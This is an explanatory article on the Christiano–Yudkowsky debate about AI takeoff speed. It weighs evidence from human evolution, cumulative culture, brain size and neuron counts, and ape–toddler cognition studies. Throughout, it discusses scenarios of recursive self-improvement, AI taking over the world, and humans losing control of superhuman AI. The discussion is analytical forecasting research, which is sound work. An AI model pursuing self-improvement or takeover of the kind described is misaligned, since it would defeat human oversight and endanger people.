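# Paul Christiano on human evolution, cultural accumulation and the speed of AI takeoff

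## Why human evolution matters to forecasts about AI

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having overwhelming ones. Researchers disagree about how long it will last, and human evolution is one of the main pieces of evidence they argue over. The ancestors of humans split from those of chimpanzees roughly seven million years ago, which is recent in the history of animal life, and humans have since come to dominate the planet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, takes this as a sign that AI could become overwhelmingly powerful very abruptly.

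Paul Christiano thinks the human case is weak evidence for such a jump. He researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. He worked on alignment at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

### Takeoff and its speeds

The dispute took its modern form in 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, with many people improving many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built roughly humanlike AI, it would far surpass human ability within a few hours to a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a guide to the later debate, presents Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradual side, though Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance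 in three.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) framed the disagreement in terms of world output, the total value of what the world produces. He defined a *slow takeoff* as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. He expected the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. Suppose that output grows by 3% a year for a long time and then doubles in a single year. Output also doubles over the four years ending with that year, but only because they include the one-year doubling, so this case fails the test.

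Christiano's "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with what Yudkowsky expects. World output now grows a little under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reasoning, describes his scenario as much faster than any mainstream view. A later Astral Codex Ten post accepted that the term is misleading, and compared gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Christiano himself said that a slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems would be transforming the economy before anyone built a superintelligent one.

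A *fast takeoff* is one in which AI passes from minor to overwhelming effects with little or nothing in between. Christiano pictured this as economic growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky objected to this picture in their September 2021 exchange. He expected growth to stay near 5% until an AI killed everyone, with no measurable boom beforehand. He argued that regulation and slow adoption would keep useful early systems out of much of the economy. The doubling test is therefore somewhat lopsided, because a four-year doubling would count strongly in Christiano's favor, but its absence could reflect slow regulators as easily as a sudden jump in the technology.

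The speed of takeoff affects how people should prepare. If takeoff is slow, researchers can experiment on systems weaker than humans, and governments will see that something extraordinary is happening. If it is fast, the safety methods that exist when it starts may have to work on the first attempt.

### The argument from chimpanzees and humans

Christiano's general reason for expecting a slow takeoff is that people usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before they build an excellent one, and the slightly worse version is already very useful. In conversations with Cotra and Yudkowsky in September 2021, he compared AI to computers, semiconductors, airplanes and solar panels, and said that Yudkowsky was in effect comparing it to nuclear weapons.

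Human evolution looks like an exception to Christiano's pattern. No living animal has nine-tenths of human ability and a tenth of human influence. The argument that he set out to answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their biology, including the general layout of the brain.
2. Only a few million years separate each of them from their last common ancestor, so natural selection had time for a limited number of changes.
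3. Their effects on the world nevertheless differ enormously. Humans build nuclear plants and travel to the Moon, and chimpanzees do nothing that comes even a small part of the way.
4. Among possible designs for a mind, therefore, there are places where a small change in design yields a huge gain in capability.
5. AI developers are also searching among possible designs for minds, so they may come upon such a place and get a similar gain in a short time.

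In this argument, "chimpanzee" is shorthand for the proper starting point, the ancestor that humans and chimpanzees share. Humans did not descend from living chimpanzees, which have been evolving since that ancestor for as long as humans have.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have and less than 10% of the environmental impact. The percentages are rhetorical, but there is a more careful argument behind them. Building a nuclear plant takes nuclear physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else. Our ancestors faced none of these problems, so selection cannot have prepared human brains for each field separately. It favored brains that could chip flint handaxes and outwit other humans, and those brains were also capable of nuclear engineering. Since selection works by adding genes, and not very many of them over such a period, Yudkowsky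 concluded that some fairly compact change must have made humans capable in a great many fields at once. This is his idea of a *core of generality*, a compact set of cognitive mechanisms that, once complete, works across very many domains.

Astral Codex Ten roughly converts evolutionary time into AI research time. If the relevant evolutionary history began about 500 million years ago, and the history of AI began with a conference at Dartmouth College in the mid-1950s, seven million years of evolution correspond to about one year of AI research. A chimpanzee-level AI would probably not double the world's output, so going from that level to human level in a year would count as a fast takeoff. Astral Codex Ten rightly calls its own comparison forced, because the two processes need not keep the same relative pace. Still, the conversion shows why people in this debate can see a gap of several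 million years as short.

### The argument in 2013 and in 2025

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used human evolution in a more technical argument about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further intelligence a mind gains by applying its intelligence to improving itself. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The key quantity was *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. A reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. In the Chicago reactor, a *k* of 1.0006 doubled the neutron level every two minutes.

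For AI, Yudkowsky calls the case with *k* below one an "intelligence fizzle." If each further step in ability took far more work than the last, so that an amount of work *w* yielded an improvement of only log(*w*), an AI that reinvested its gains would soon stall.

Yudkowsky thinks the fossil record is evidence against the difficulty of improving brains rising so steeply. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the one before, going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans should have taken ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. Improving brains thus kept yielding good returns, even through blind mutation and selection. Throughout that time, the selection pressure on brains came from outside and stayed fairly steady. An AI that could redesign itself would apply more pressure to its own improvement as it grew more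 capable, and Yudkowsky infers that its progress would accelerate sharply.

In this version, Yudkowsky attributes the explosion to the AI's work on itself. The argument does not rely on a sudden jump between apes and humans, and he describes the evolutionary curve as linear or moderately steeper than linear. In 2021 he relied much more on the idea that a small change in design had produced much greater generality. The two arguments are independent, so someone who explains away the apparent jump between chimpanzees and humans still has to deal with self-improvement.

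Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), the book's central claim is that humans will by default lose control of superhuman AI if they build it. An entry in the online supplement to the first chapter, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, again uses a nuclear reaction as an example of a "threshold effect," in which a little more of the same material produces a very different outcome. The entry cites humans and chimpanzees as evidence of at least one such threshold in intelligence. It argues that both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that humans have no extra engineering module that would explain the Moon landings.

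The emphasis has shifted since 2013, when Yudkowsky wrote that human and chimpanzee brains almost certainly differed in their algorithms, meaning more in how they process information than in size. The supplement allows for some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex in humans, but gives size as the main difference in gross anatomy, with human brains three or four times larger. It also says that brains in the human line got slightly bigger and better one step at a time. A threefold or fourfold increase is small by the standards of AI. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion.

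Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not know what carried humans over the threshold. They mention communication, abstract concepts, and a mixture of abilities that each had to become good enough. They also concede that language or science might not act as a threshold for AI, since AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the beginning. Their case for danger requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses humans, whether or not takeoff is fast. They see the possibility of thresholds as a reason to act early.

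### Cumulative culture

Communication deserves more than a mention among the candidates, because no individual human ever had the abilities that set the species apart in the comparison with chimpanzees. Travel to the Moon, for example, depends on *cumulative culture*, which is knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations, until no individual could have invented them alone.

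The steam engine is an example. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built an engine that pumped water out of mines, drawing on earlier discoveries about air pressure and the skills of generations of metalworkers. Half a century later James Watt, while repairing a model of Newcomen's engine, saw that it wasted heat by cooling its cylinder at every stroke, and he added a separate chamber for condensing the steam. Richard Trevithick used high-pressure steam, which allowed a smaller engine, and in 1804 he ran a locomotive on rails. All this took less than a century, or about four human generations, which is far too little time for natural selection to have given Trevithick a noticeably better brain than Newcomen's.

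Cultural and genetic change differ in how they spread as well as in speed. A useful mutation begins in one individual, who can pass it only to descendants, and it usually takes many generations to become common. But a useful technique can reach anyone able to learn it. Watt could start from Newcomen's design even though the two were unrelated and Newcomen had been dead for more than thirty years. People also pass on improvements they made during their own lives, often on purpose, and writing preserves those improvements when nobody nearby remembers them.

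This makes it harder to measure what the human brain gained over the ape brain. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that humans are more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better, and that any share of the Moon landing credited to population or writing cannot also be credited to better brains. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, goes further and calls the gap in understanding and technology a zero-to-one difference that cannot happen again. On that view, it would be a mistake to expect the gap between AI and humans to resemble the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

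### Christiano's answer

Christiano published "Takeoff speeds" on his blog, *The Sideways View*, on February 24, 2018. On September 14, 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in an online chat, and then he and Christiano argued about it. They continued on September 20 and 21 with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, and MIRI released transcripts of these discussions late that year. Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the evolutionary comparison in a conversation that ran through October and November 2021 and came out in February 2022.

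Christiano makes three claims about human evolution across these texts. The central claim of the 2018 essay concerns the *selection target*, the trait or result that an optimizing process rewards. He argues that evolution mostly did not select chimpanzees or their ancestors for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so we should not be surprised that these abilities improved quickly once selection began to favor them. AI companies, by contrast, will be trying to make their systems useful all along. If Christiano is right, human evolution could be a poor guide to AI even if it was as abrupt as Yudkowsky believes.

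In the September 2021 conversations, he also attributed the difference between chimpanzees and humans mainly to brain size and improvements of a kind already under way among primates. This reduces the need to assume a new mechanism that appeared only in the human line.

He also claims that culture took over gradually. By his rough dating, brains were already changing extraordinarily fast millions of years ago, human culture was developing rapidly by hundreds of thousands of years ago, and it had sped up again by tens of thousands of years ago. He sees a *crossover point* in this history, when a new source of progress becomes as fast as the one it replaces, and he expects AI to take over the work of improving AI in the same way.

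## Was evolution selecting for what made humans dominant?

Christiano set out his claim about the selection target in a short passage of "Takeoff speeds" headed "Humans vs. chimps."

### From chimpanzees to AI companies

Christiano argues that chimpanzees leave more offspring by finding food, staying healthy and competing for mates, and hardly ever by improving technology, doing science or adding to shared knowledge. The two sets of tasks overlap a little, and he thinks evolution would never have produced humans otherwise. But the overlap is small enough that he would not be surprised if some simple changes could make a chimpanzee much better at accumulating culture. Such changes could fail to spread for millions of years if they did little to help the animals that had them reproduce.

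The traits that selection favors can also change quickly. For example, once the members of a group have useful techniques to learn from each other, being good at learning them becomes an advantage. That ability may then improve fast, and anyone who looks only at the resulting technology will see a sudden jump.

One could object that evolution always selects for fitness, meaning success in leaving descendants, and that humans have been extraordinarily fit. Christiano answers that selection does not favor a trait for what it will do for an animal's distant descendants. Selection also acts on individuals, and a person who passes knowledge on to the next generation gains very little by it, even though intelligence has been enormously valuable to groups of humans.

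He then claims more generally that a measure being optimized by people or natural selection tends to change smoothly, while other measures can jump suddenly. In a 2018 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he gave the example of the number of books in the world. Nobody was trying to increase it, and it rose sharply once books became an efficient way of doing something. He expects no such jump in things people were working on directly, such as how quickly information travels.

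*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives some support for this (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities). The group measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare on measures that people care about, and the group had verified only around five. It left out cases in which a measure rises from zero for the first time, and human culture may be such a case. But the group argues that an important first step should also show up as a jump in some broader, older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

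The last premise is that AI companies try to make their systems useful and keep the versions that are. Christiano concedes that a single system can change abruptly during training, much as a species can when the rewards shift, but he says this does not happen to the research field as a whole. An AI about as sophisticated as a chimpanzee would therefore be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

In the interview, Christiano thought that if evolution had been selecting for creatures that build civilizations, it would have produced cruder technological civilizations earlier. To the extent that AI makes a similar jump, he expected it to come sooner and to produce something much less intelligent than a human. He compared this to chess, where a computation much smaller than an insect's brain beats any human, because human brains did not evolve to play it. Human brains are better suited to science than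 to chess, but nobody knows by how much, and he found it conceivable that a crow-sized intelligence designed for science would be better at it than people.

### How far the human case can shift an estimate

Christiano also argued from probability that there is a limit to how much anyone should learn from the human case, even if his story is unproven. Suppose one view is gradual, holding that intelligence improves like most technologies, and the other is jumpy, holding that small changes in design can bring enormous gains. Let *s* be the probability that someone with the gradual view would give Christiano's story before looking at human history.

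If the story is true, we should expect a jump like the human one. The probability of that jump is therefore at least *s* under the gradual view, and it is at most 1 under the jumpy view. By Bayes' rule, the human case can multiply the odds in favor of the jumpy view by at most 1/*s*.

Someone who starts with a 20% belief in the jumpy view has odds of 1 to 4. If *s* is 0.5, the human case can at most double those odds to 2 to 4, so the belief rises to at most 33%. That ceiling is about 22% if *s* is 0.9 and about 71% if *s* is 0.1. The calculation also assumes that the story makes the jump certain. If the story made it only 60% likely, the 0.5 would become 0.3 and the ceiling would rise from 33% to 45%.

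The result depends heavily on *s*, which is hard to estimate when we already know how human history turned out. Yudkowsky objected that theories often deserve a low prior probability when they explain away the few awkward facts we have. His warning is fair, but it applies more to some claims than others. Selection's lack of foresight is ordinary biology, not an assumption invented to defend a view about AI. It is much less certain that this lack of foresight explains why human power grew so abruptly.

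### Yudkowsky's reply

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in September 2021, Yudkowsky said it had "an argument from ignorance" at its core. In his view, Christiano had shown that evolution and AI research differ, then gone back to expecting smooth progress as though that were the default. Yudkowsky wanted a worked-out account of how effort turned into ability during human evolution, and how it would do so when people build AI. He thought his own 2013 paper had at least attempted this.

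He also thought the human case was evidence for a core of generality, whatever evolution had been selecting for, and that AI researchers could come across a design with the same property. His example from AI was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He said it added only a little to earlier AI technology, yet broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

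Yudkowsky agreed that generality should grow at least somewhat differently when people aim for it, since neither chimpanzees nor humans evolved under selection for it. He also found it very plausible that the first AI with general abilities would be less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But he did not think this implied a four-year doubling of the world economy, because developers might soon give that AI a hundred times more computing power, and it might have skills that no early primate had, such as writing code.

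The existence of such designs does not show whether lesser versions of them would have been useful. Yudkowsky says evolution passed through no creature with nearly human generality and a tenth of human impact because cognition does not work that way, while Christiano says evolution was not selecting for such a creature. Evolution ran only once, under one set of rewards, so the gap between living apes and humans fits both explanations.

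One can also accept the small change without supposing that it made brains much better at learning. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes the apparent jump to a flaw in how animals learn. What an animal learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies. Once our ancestors could pass on more than a trivial amount of knowledge, it began to accumulate.

### Would an investor have backed early humans?

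Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the question that autumn, and Yudkowsky tried a different argument. He pictured general intelligence as a substance, "G," that brains produce. In his picture, a large amount of G can produce almost anything else, but a small amount achieves little. He pointed out that a thousand years ago, cheetahs and peregrine falcons were still faster than any human.

He then imagined replacing natural selection with an owner for each species, who has the foresight of a modern investor and can copy successful rivals and put money where the returns are easy to predict. The owner of the cheetahs would spend it on muscles and tendons, and might envy falcons. Until very late, owners would have no reason to copy humans, who were not the fastest at anything relevant. This is a serious challenge to Christiano's last premise, because if a little general intelligence brings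 no advantage, developers who select for usefulness will neglect it just as evolution did.

Christiano agreed with most of the comparison once he and Yudkowsky had worked out what each part represented. Faster cheetahs correspond to more profitable robots, and successive human ancestors correspond to increasingly general AI systems. Just as humans eventually built cars, general AI will eventually build better robots. Yudkowsky said that if AI repeated this history exactly, it would become able to build better robots about an hour before it could take over the world, though he added that this was not his median estimate.

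Christiano replied that the comparison leaves out the engineers. Early humans could not help natural selection design a better cheetah, but an AI can help people design robots and AI. He therefore wanted to know when AI would start replacing humans in research and development. He thought that general AI would be mediocre before it was great, and that the mediocre version would already be "spectacularly valuable" for speeding up research, mostly on AI itself. His best guess was that this would start years before AI transformed everything. Yudkowsky thought that if an AI could replace people at designing robots, the world was about to end or had already ended.

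Evolution cannot settle that disagreement, since it has no equivalent of AI doing AI research. But Christiano's point weakens the cheetah example, because early general AI could attract investment without beating any specialized machine at its own task.

He also denied that general intelligence was useless to early humans. He argued that human brains are far better than other animals' brains at controlling a body, with more dexterity and better planning of movement, and that building a brain that can do science is a similar problem to building one that can move a body very well. He attributed humans' slowness to their bodies. He expected that a human brain running an elephant's body would beat a real elephant without using tools, after some practice or a short period of evolution to adjust.

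Yudkowsky called this a strange view and wondered whether it was a crux of their disagreement. He granted that a human mind might win in an elephant's body, but said an unarmed person would be unwise to wrestle a chimpanzee. Christiano said he did not know much about motor control and could change his mind. He predicted that experts on animal intelligence would mostly agree with him, but cited no measurements. If he was wrong, he would take it as a sign that AGI differs from other machine learning more than he had thought, but that alone would not persuade him to expect a fast takeoff.

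Christiano conceded that human evolution looks more like Yudkowsky's picture of AI than his own in one respect. A single species won almost everything, and its nearest competitors were, in his words, "tens of millions of years behind." But companies, unlike species, can raise money and hire people worldwide to work on one project, and he expects large coalitions of this kind to beat small ones.

### Why other animals lack cumulative culture

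If a few simple changes could have given chimpanzees a growing culture, it is odd that no other animal has one. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, took up this puzzle in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He distinguished general cognitive skills such as memory, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees are pretty good at the general and social ones, he thought, and seriously lack the cultural ones. He gave very rough probabilities for the main reason:

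| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's estimate |
|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful to an animal whose other abilities are below human level | 40% |
| Selection does not directly favor them in such animals | 45% |
| They are too complex for such animals to acquire | 15% |

Only the 45% explanation fits Christiano's argument well. Ngo thought that the other two, which total 55%, both made rapid gains in AI more likely. In each, a species or an AI needs other abilities first, but could then gain a powerful new one quickly.

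To show how culture might suddenly become useful, Ngo cited Lewis and Laland's *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, which formally evaluates the common idea that culture accumulates only if people copy each other accurately. Suppose a skill passes from one individual to the next, and each learner copies it correctly with probability *p*. The chain breaks at the first failure, which comes on average at attempt number 1/(1 − *p*). That is the tenth attempt when *p* is 90% and the twentieth when it is 95%, so an improvement of five percentage points doubles the expected length of the chain. Improving from 50% to 55% would lengthen it by only about a tenth.

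A species whose memory or attention was slowly improving could therefore get little from culture for a long time and then a great deal. Still, the formula gives a curve that steepens without any sudden step. *Beyond social learning* (2021) argues that cumulative culture depends as critically on cognitive flexibility as on accurate copying, since somebody has to come up with the improvements that others copy.

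Ngo also explained why selection might fail to favor useful cultural skills. Language needs a listener as well as a speaker, so the first animal with a talent for it gains little. Speakers may lie, and listeners who get honest information may never return the favor. But many kinds of altruism have overcome similar obstacles, often by starting among relatives, and Laland has suggested that language did too. Ngo found it hard to see why chimpanzees would have evolved altruistic behavior but not an early form of culture, if culture would have helped them more. He still considered this explanation the most likely, because he could imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of deliberate breeding.

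### Overlooking something and not selecting for it

Ngo also thought that even if evolution missed something simple and important for millions of years, AI researchers might miss simple improvements for a long time too. He mentioned how the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limitations of such networks. He also suspected that nobody who hadn't seen an example of cultural learning would have predicted that it would be so valuable to chimpanzees.

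If computing power keeps growing while researchers overlook an idea, the idea may have a much bigger effect when someone finds it. Developers also have trouble rewarding exactly what they want. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text and hoped that other skills would follow, so its training did not directly reward usefulness. Ngo expected this mismatch to become a bigger problem as AI systems became more sophisticated. But he recognized that usefulness might still grow smoothly, because people can fill in for whatever an AI cannot do, whereas an animal has to do everything for itself.

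Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue all simple but powerful improvements to AI. A commenter reasoned that Christiano's argument needs both claims to be true, which gives it a 15% chance, and asked why Ngo had not moved much further toward expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo replied that he was assessing a rebuttal of a rebuttal of one piece of evidence, and that by then the discussion had left out most of what matters.

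Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, thought the 50% question was the wrong one. Humans evolved, so there must have been simple changes that improved culture. In Shah's view, Christiano's argument is about what evolution was selecting for and does not depend on how well it was selecting. Even if people were as bad at optimizing as evolution was, Shah would expect continuous progress as long as they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness.

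To illustrate this, Shah imagined a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late, because a problem in relativity requires it, and learns it unusually fast. A graph of the student's skill at algebra would show a sudden jump. It would be strange to blame the jump on a mistake in how the student had learned algebra, since until then the student was trying to learn physics.

Ngo answered that culture eventually increased fitness a great deal, so one can equally say that evolution was selecting for fitness and doing it badly. To separate their views, he proposed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for many generations, always choosing the ones that seem to be making the most progress toward a technological civilization. Shah expected the monkeys' progress to be much more continuous than that of human ancestors, and Ngo leaned slightly the other way.

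Shah also asked whether a monkey with a mutation that gave it a little culture would have more offspring. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) suggests that often it would not. According to the paper, accurate copying evolves when learning things for oneself is demanding and infrequent, and it is more robust when the traits to copy are simple and the problems they solve are easy. These restrictive conditions could explain why many animals learn from each other but very few build on what they learn. This supports Christiano's premise that selection did not steadily favor culture. It gives less support to the idea that a breeder could have produced culture smoothly, because an animal that copies well may still lack other abilities it needs to make much use of what it copies.

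## What changed between apes and humans: brain size, a new design or culture

There are three main accounts of what human ancestors gained that chimpanzees lack. The first is that humans simply have more neurons of the kind other primates have. The second is that the human brain has a new cognitive design and gets more out of each neuron. The third is that humans became much better at learning from each other, and culture then supplied most of what makes them look clever.

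These accounts make different predictions. If size made the difference, a human brain should look like an ape brain enlarged along the usual primate pattern, and people should beat apes at every kind of mental task. If a new design made the difference, many genes that affect the brain's circuits should have changed since the human and ape lines split. If cultural learning made the difference, children too young for school should be much better than apes at learning from others but only about as good at solving physical problems. More than one account can be true, since a species that depends on learning from others also has more use for a large brain.

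### Christiano's case for brain size

On September 21, 2021, Cotra asked Yudkowsky what he would think about AI if the step from chimpanzees to humans had mostly been an increase in brain size. He said that would be "a pretty different world." If the human lineage had just kept adding more of the same and getting predictable returns, he would find intelligence less dangerous by default.

Christiano held roughly that view. He guessed that brain size or the number of neurons mattered most, perhaps just the neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He also included "more of the same" changes, meaning improvements in how brains process information that tend to come with size.

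His main reason was that the trend is older than humans. As he understood it, brains had been growing faster and faster in primates and birds, but not in other animals. Chimpanzees are also extraordinarily clever by animal standards. It would be a strange coincidence if apes were already exceptional and humans then became exceptional for an unrelated reason.

Christiano also roughly checked the brain-size explanation by extending the effect of brain size on intelligence among living people down to a brain as small as a chimpanzee's. The result was about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of about 40. He had expected chimpanzees to be obviously less capable than this estimate. They seemed to be in the same range, given "modest adaptations for culture," so he took the size explanation more seriously.

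Yudkowsky thought this was blatantly false. He pointed out that people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains, not small healthy ones, and said that what humans do "is not just scaled-up chimpstuff." Christiano replied that his point was the size of the predicted gap, which corresponds to a completely debilitating disability. The estimate shows that brain size alone could matter enormously, but it is weak evidence that size was the cause, because it extrapolates from differences among people to a brain about a third as large, and Christiano gave no calculation for it.

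### Elephants and dinosaurs

Yudkowsky's main objection was that if bigger brains reliably bring more intelligence, large animals should have become intelligent first. An elephant's brain is three or four times the size of a human's. Extra brain tissue also uses a smaller share of a large animal's energy, so each step toward intelligence by this path should have been easier for large dinosaurs. Since they did not take it, he concluded that the human line must have started with better algorithms, which made each added synapse (a connection between neurons) more useful.

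Christiano answered that elephants need big brains mostly to run big bodies, and he thought they had far fewer synapses than humans. Yudkowsky said that elephants would then only need to add synapses, which would take little extra energy. Christiano replied that evolution does not produce everything an animal has the energy to support. He gave the example of birds, which have small, clever brains that use little energy, while primates never evolved brains as efficient. He thought that elephants would probably have become highly intelligent within 100 million years or so, and dinosaurs within hundreds of millions, if other lineages had not done so sooner. He thought primates beat birds "by a hair."

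Cotra summarized the disagreement as one about how strongly selection favors intelligence. On her reading, Christiano thought intelligence depends mainly on the number of neurons or synapses and that selection favored it only moderately, though more in birds and primates. She took Yudkowsky to think that intelligence would be valuable in most environments, so dinosaurs would have had brains like ours if brain size were enough. Yudkowsky amended this slightly. He said early humans' surroundings were not special enough to be unique in geological time. He added that the part of their way of life that rewarded thinking came from their greater intelligence, so it could not explain how that intelligence began.

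In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted neurons in samples from half the brain of one adult African elephant. They estimated that the whole brain had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The elephant may need so many there to control its trunk. Its cortex weighed twice as much as a human one but had only a third as many neurons.

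| Animal | Neurons in the cortex (billions) |
|---|---|
| Human | 16.3 |
| Gorilla and orangutan | about 9 (estimate) |
| Chimpanzee | about 8 (estimate) |
| African elephant | 5.6 |
| Macaques and baboon | 1 to 3 |

On these figures, humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, which Herculano-Houzel and colleagues say is expected for a primate brain enlarged to human size. The exact ratio is uncertain because estimates for humans vary. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons in the human cortex. If the chimpanzee estimate is right, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.6.

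Large animals have so few cortical neurons because, when a species evolves more of them, the neurons usually become larger and more thinly spread. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the density of neurons in the cortex falls with their number *N* roughly as *N* to the power −0.15 in primates and −0.69 in the other mammals studied. Since the weight of the cortex is the number of neurons divided by their density, ten times as many neurons would make a primate's cortex about 14 times heavier and another mammal's about 49 times heavier. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, a study of hoofed mammals, reports that the gorilla and the giraffe both have a cortex of around 400 grams, but the gorilla's has about five times as many neurons.

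These findings weaken the elephant objection considerably. An elephant was not most of the way to a human mind, and it would have needed much more extra tissue than a primate to add the same number of cortical neurons. Yudkowsky was right that primates began with a better design, although the counts show only that their neurons were packed more densely, not that their brains used better algorithms. The counts also cannot prove that cortical neurons are what makes an animal intelligent. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues examined a single elephant, and they noted that nobody had yet compared synapses, patterns of connection or the prefrontal cortex across these species. Yudkowsky had cited the prefrontal cortex as a sign that the human brain had not simply grown, because he believed this region had expanded twice as fast as the rest.

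Dinosaurs remain an open question because nobody can count their neurons, and estimates have to rely on skull shape and living relatives.

### How much changed after the split?

The dense primate cortex is much older than the human line, and Yudkowsky's argument was also mostly about earlier changes. Cotra pointed out that he had argued for better algorithms somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not for a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his view did not require one in the same way. He thought natural selection was smooth enough that 95% of the relevant improvements should already have existed in the last common ancestor of the two species.

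He was nearly certain that the human line had started with brain algorithms that scaled better than those of dinosaurs. He was less certain, though still confident, that even these algorithms did not scale very well by themselves, and that many gene variants affecting brain circuits must have spread while human brains were getting bigger. Only this second belief is about what happened after humans and chimpanzees split. The failure of dinosaurs to become intelligent does little to support it, because humans and chimpanzees share everything their ancestors evolved before the split.

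Christiano and Yudkowsky compared how big the later changes might have been to the difference between two kinds of neural network. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory, while a transformer, the design behind the GPT models, relates the words of a passage directly to each other. Yudkowsky said that if GPT-style systems stopped improving with size and needed an innovation like the transformer to get much further, that would support the view that humans differ qualitatively from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees.

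Christiano thought that even the transformer was a fairly modest step. He estimated that LSTMs with continued small fixes were only about a factor of three behind transformers at modeling language. He would accept differences of this kind between humans and ancestors with brains a third as large, if there had been about ten similar ones earlier. Yudkowsky asked about 27 such differences since those ancestors and 243 before them. Christiano accepted that ratio too, but said that 27 steps as big as the transformer was not plausible. Yudkowsky said he was confused again about where they disagreed.

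Cotra suggested that Christiano expects the major innovations to come while systems are still weak, as they did in small birds and early primates, followed by a long period of growth and routine adjustments. Christiano said this sounded vaguely right, and that by "routine" he meant roughly predictable. He can therefore allow that the human brain has some new design features while denying that any one of them was likely to transform its abilities.

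Genetic evidence suggests that a small change may have been enough to enlarge the brain. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, a review, describes experiments on organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in the laboratory. One stage in the division of the cells that give rise to neurons took 17.5 hours in human tissue and 12.8 in chimpanzee tissue. The review links the larger human brain to extra rounds of division early in development, when each of these cells splits into two of the same kind. Each round doubles the number of these cells, so one extra round could by itself double the number of neurons if later development stayed the same.

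Small changes in gene regulation might therefore explain much of the difference between apes and humans, and the result would still be a primate brain. This supports Christiano's view of *what* changed. But it also fits Yudkowsky's premise that a small genetic change can have very large effects, and it doesn't rule out the circuit changes he expects.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

The size account can also be tested on behavior. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared it with what they call the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*. This hypothesis holds that humans have special skills for communicating with and learning from others, which appear early in childhood, and that they acquire most of their other abilities through these skills, so a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively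 human abilities.

The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care center in Africa and Indonesia. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward when its container moved, or using a person's cues to find food. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have outperformed the apes by about as much on physical tasks as on social ones.

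| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling which tools would work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

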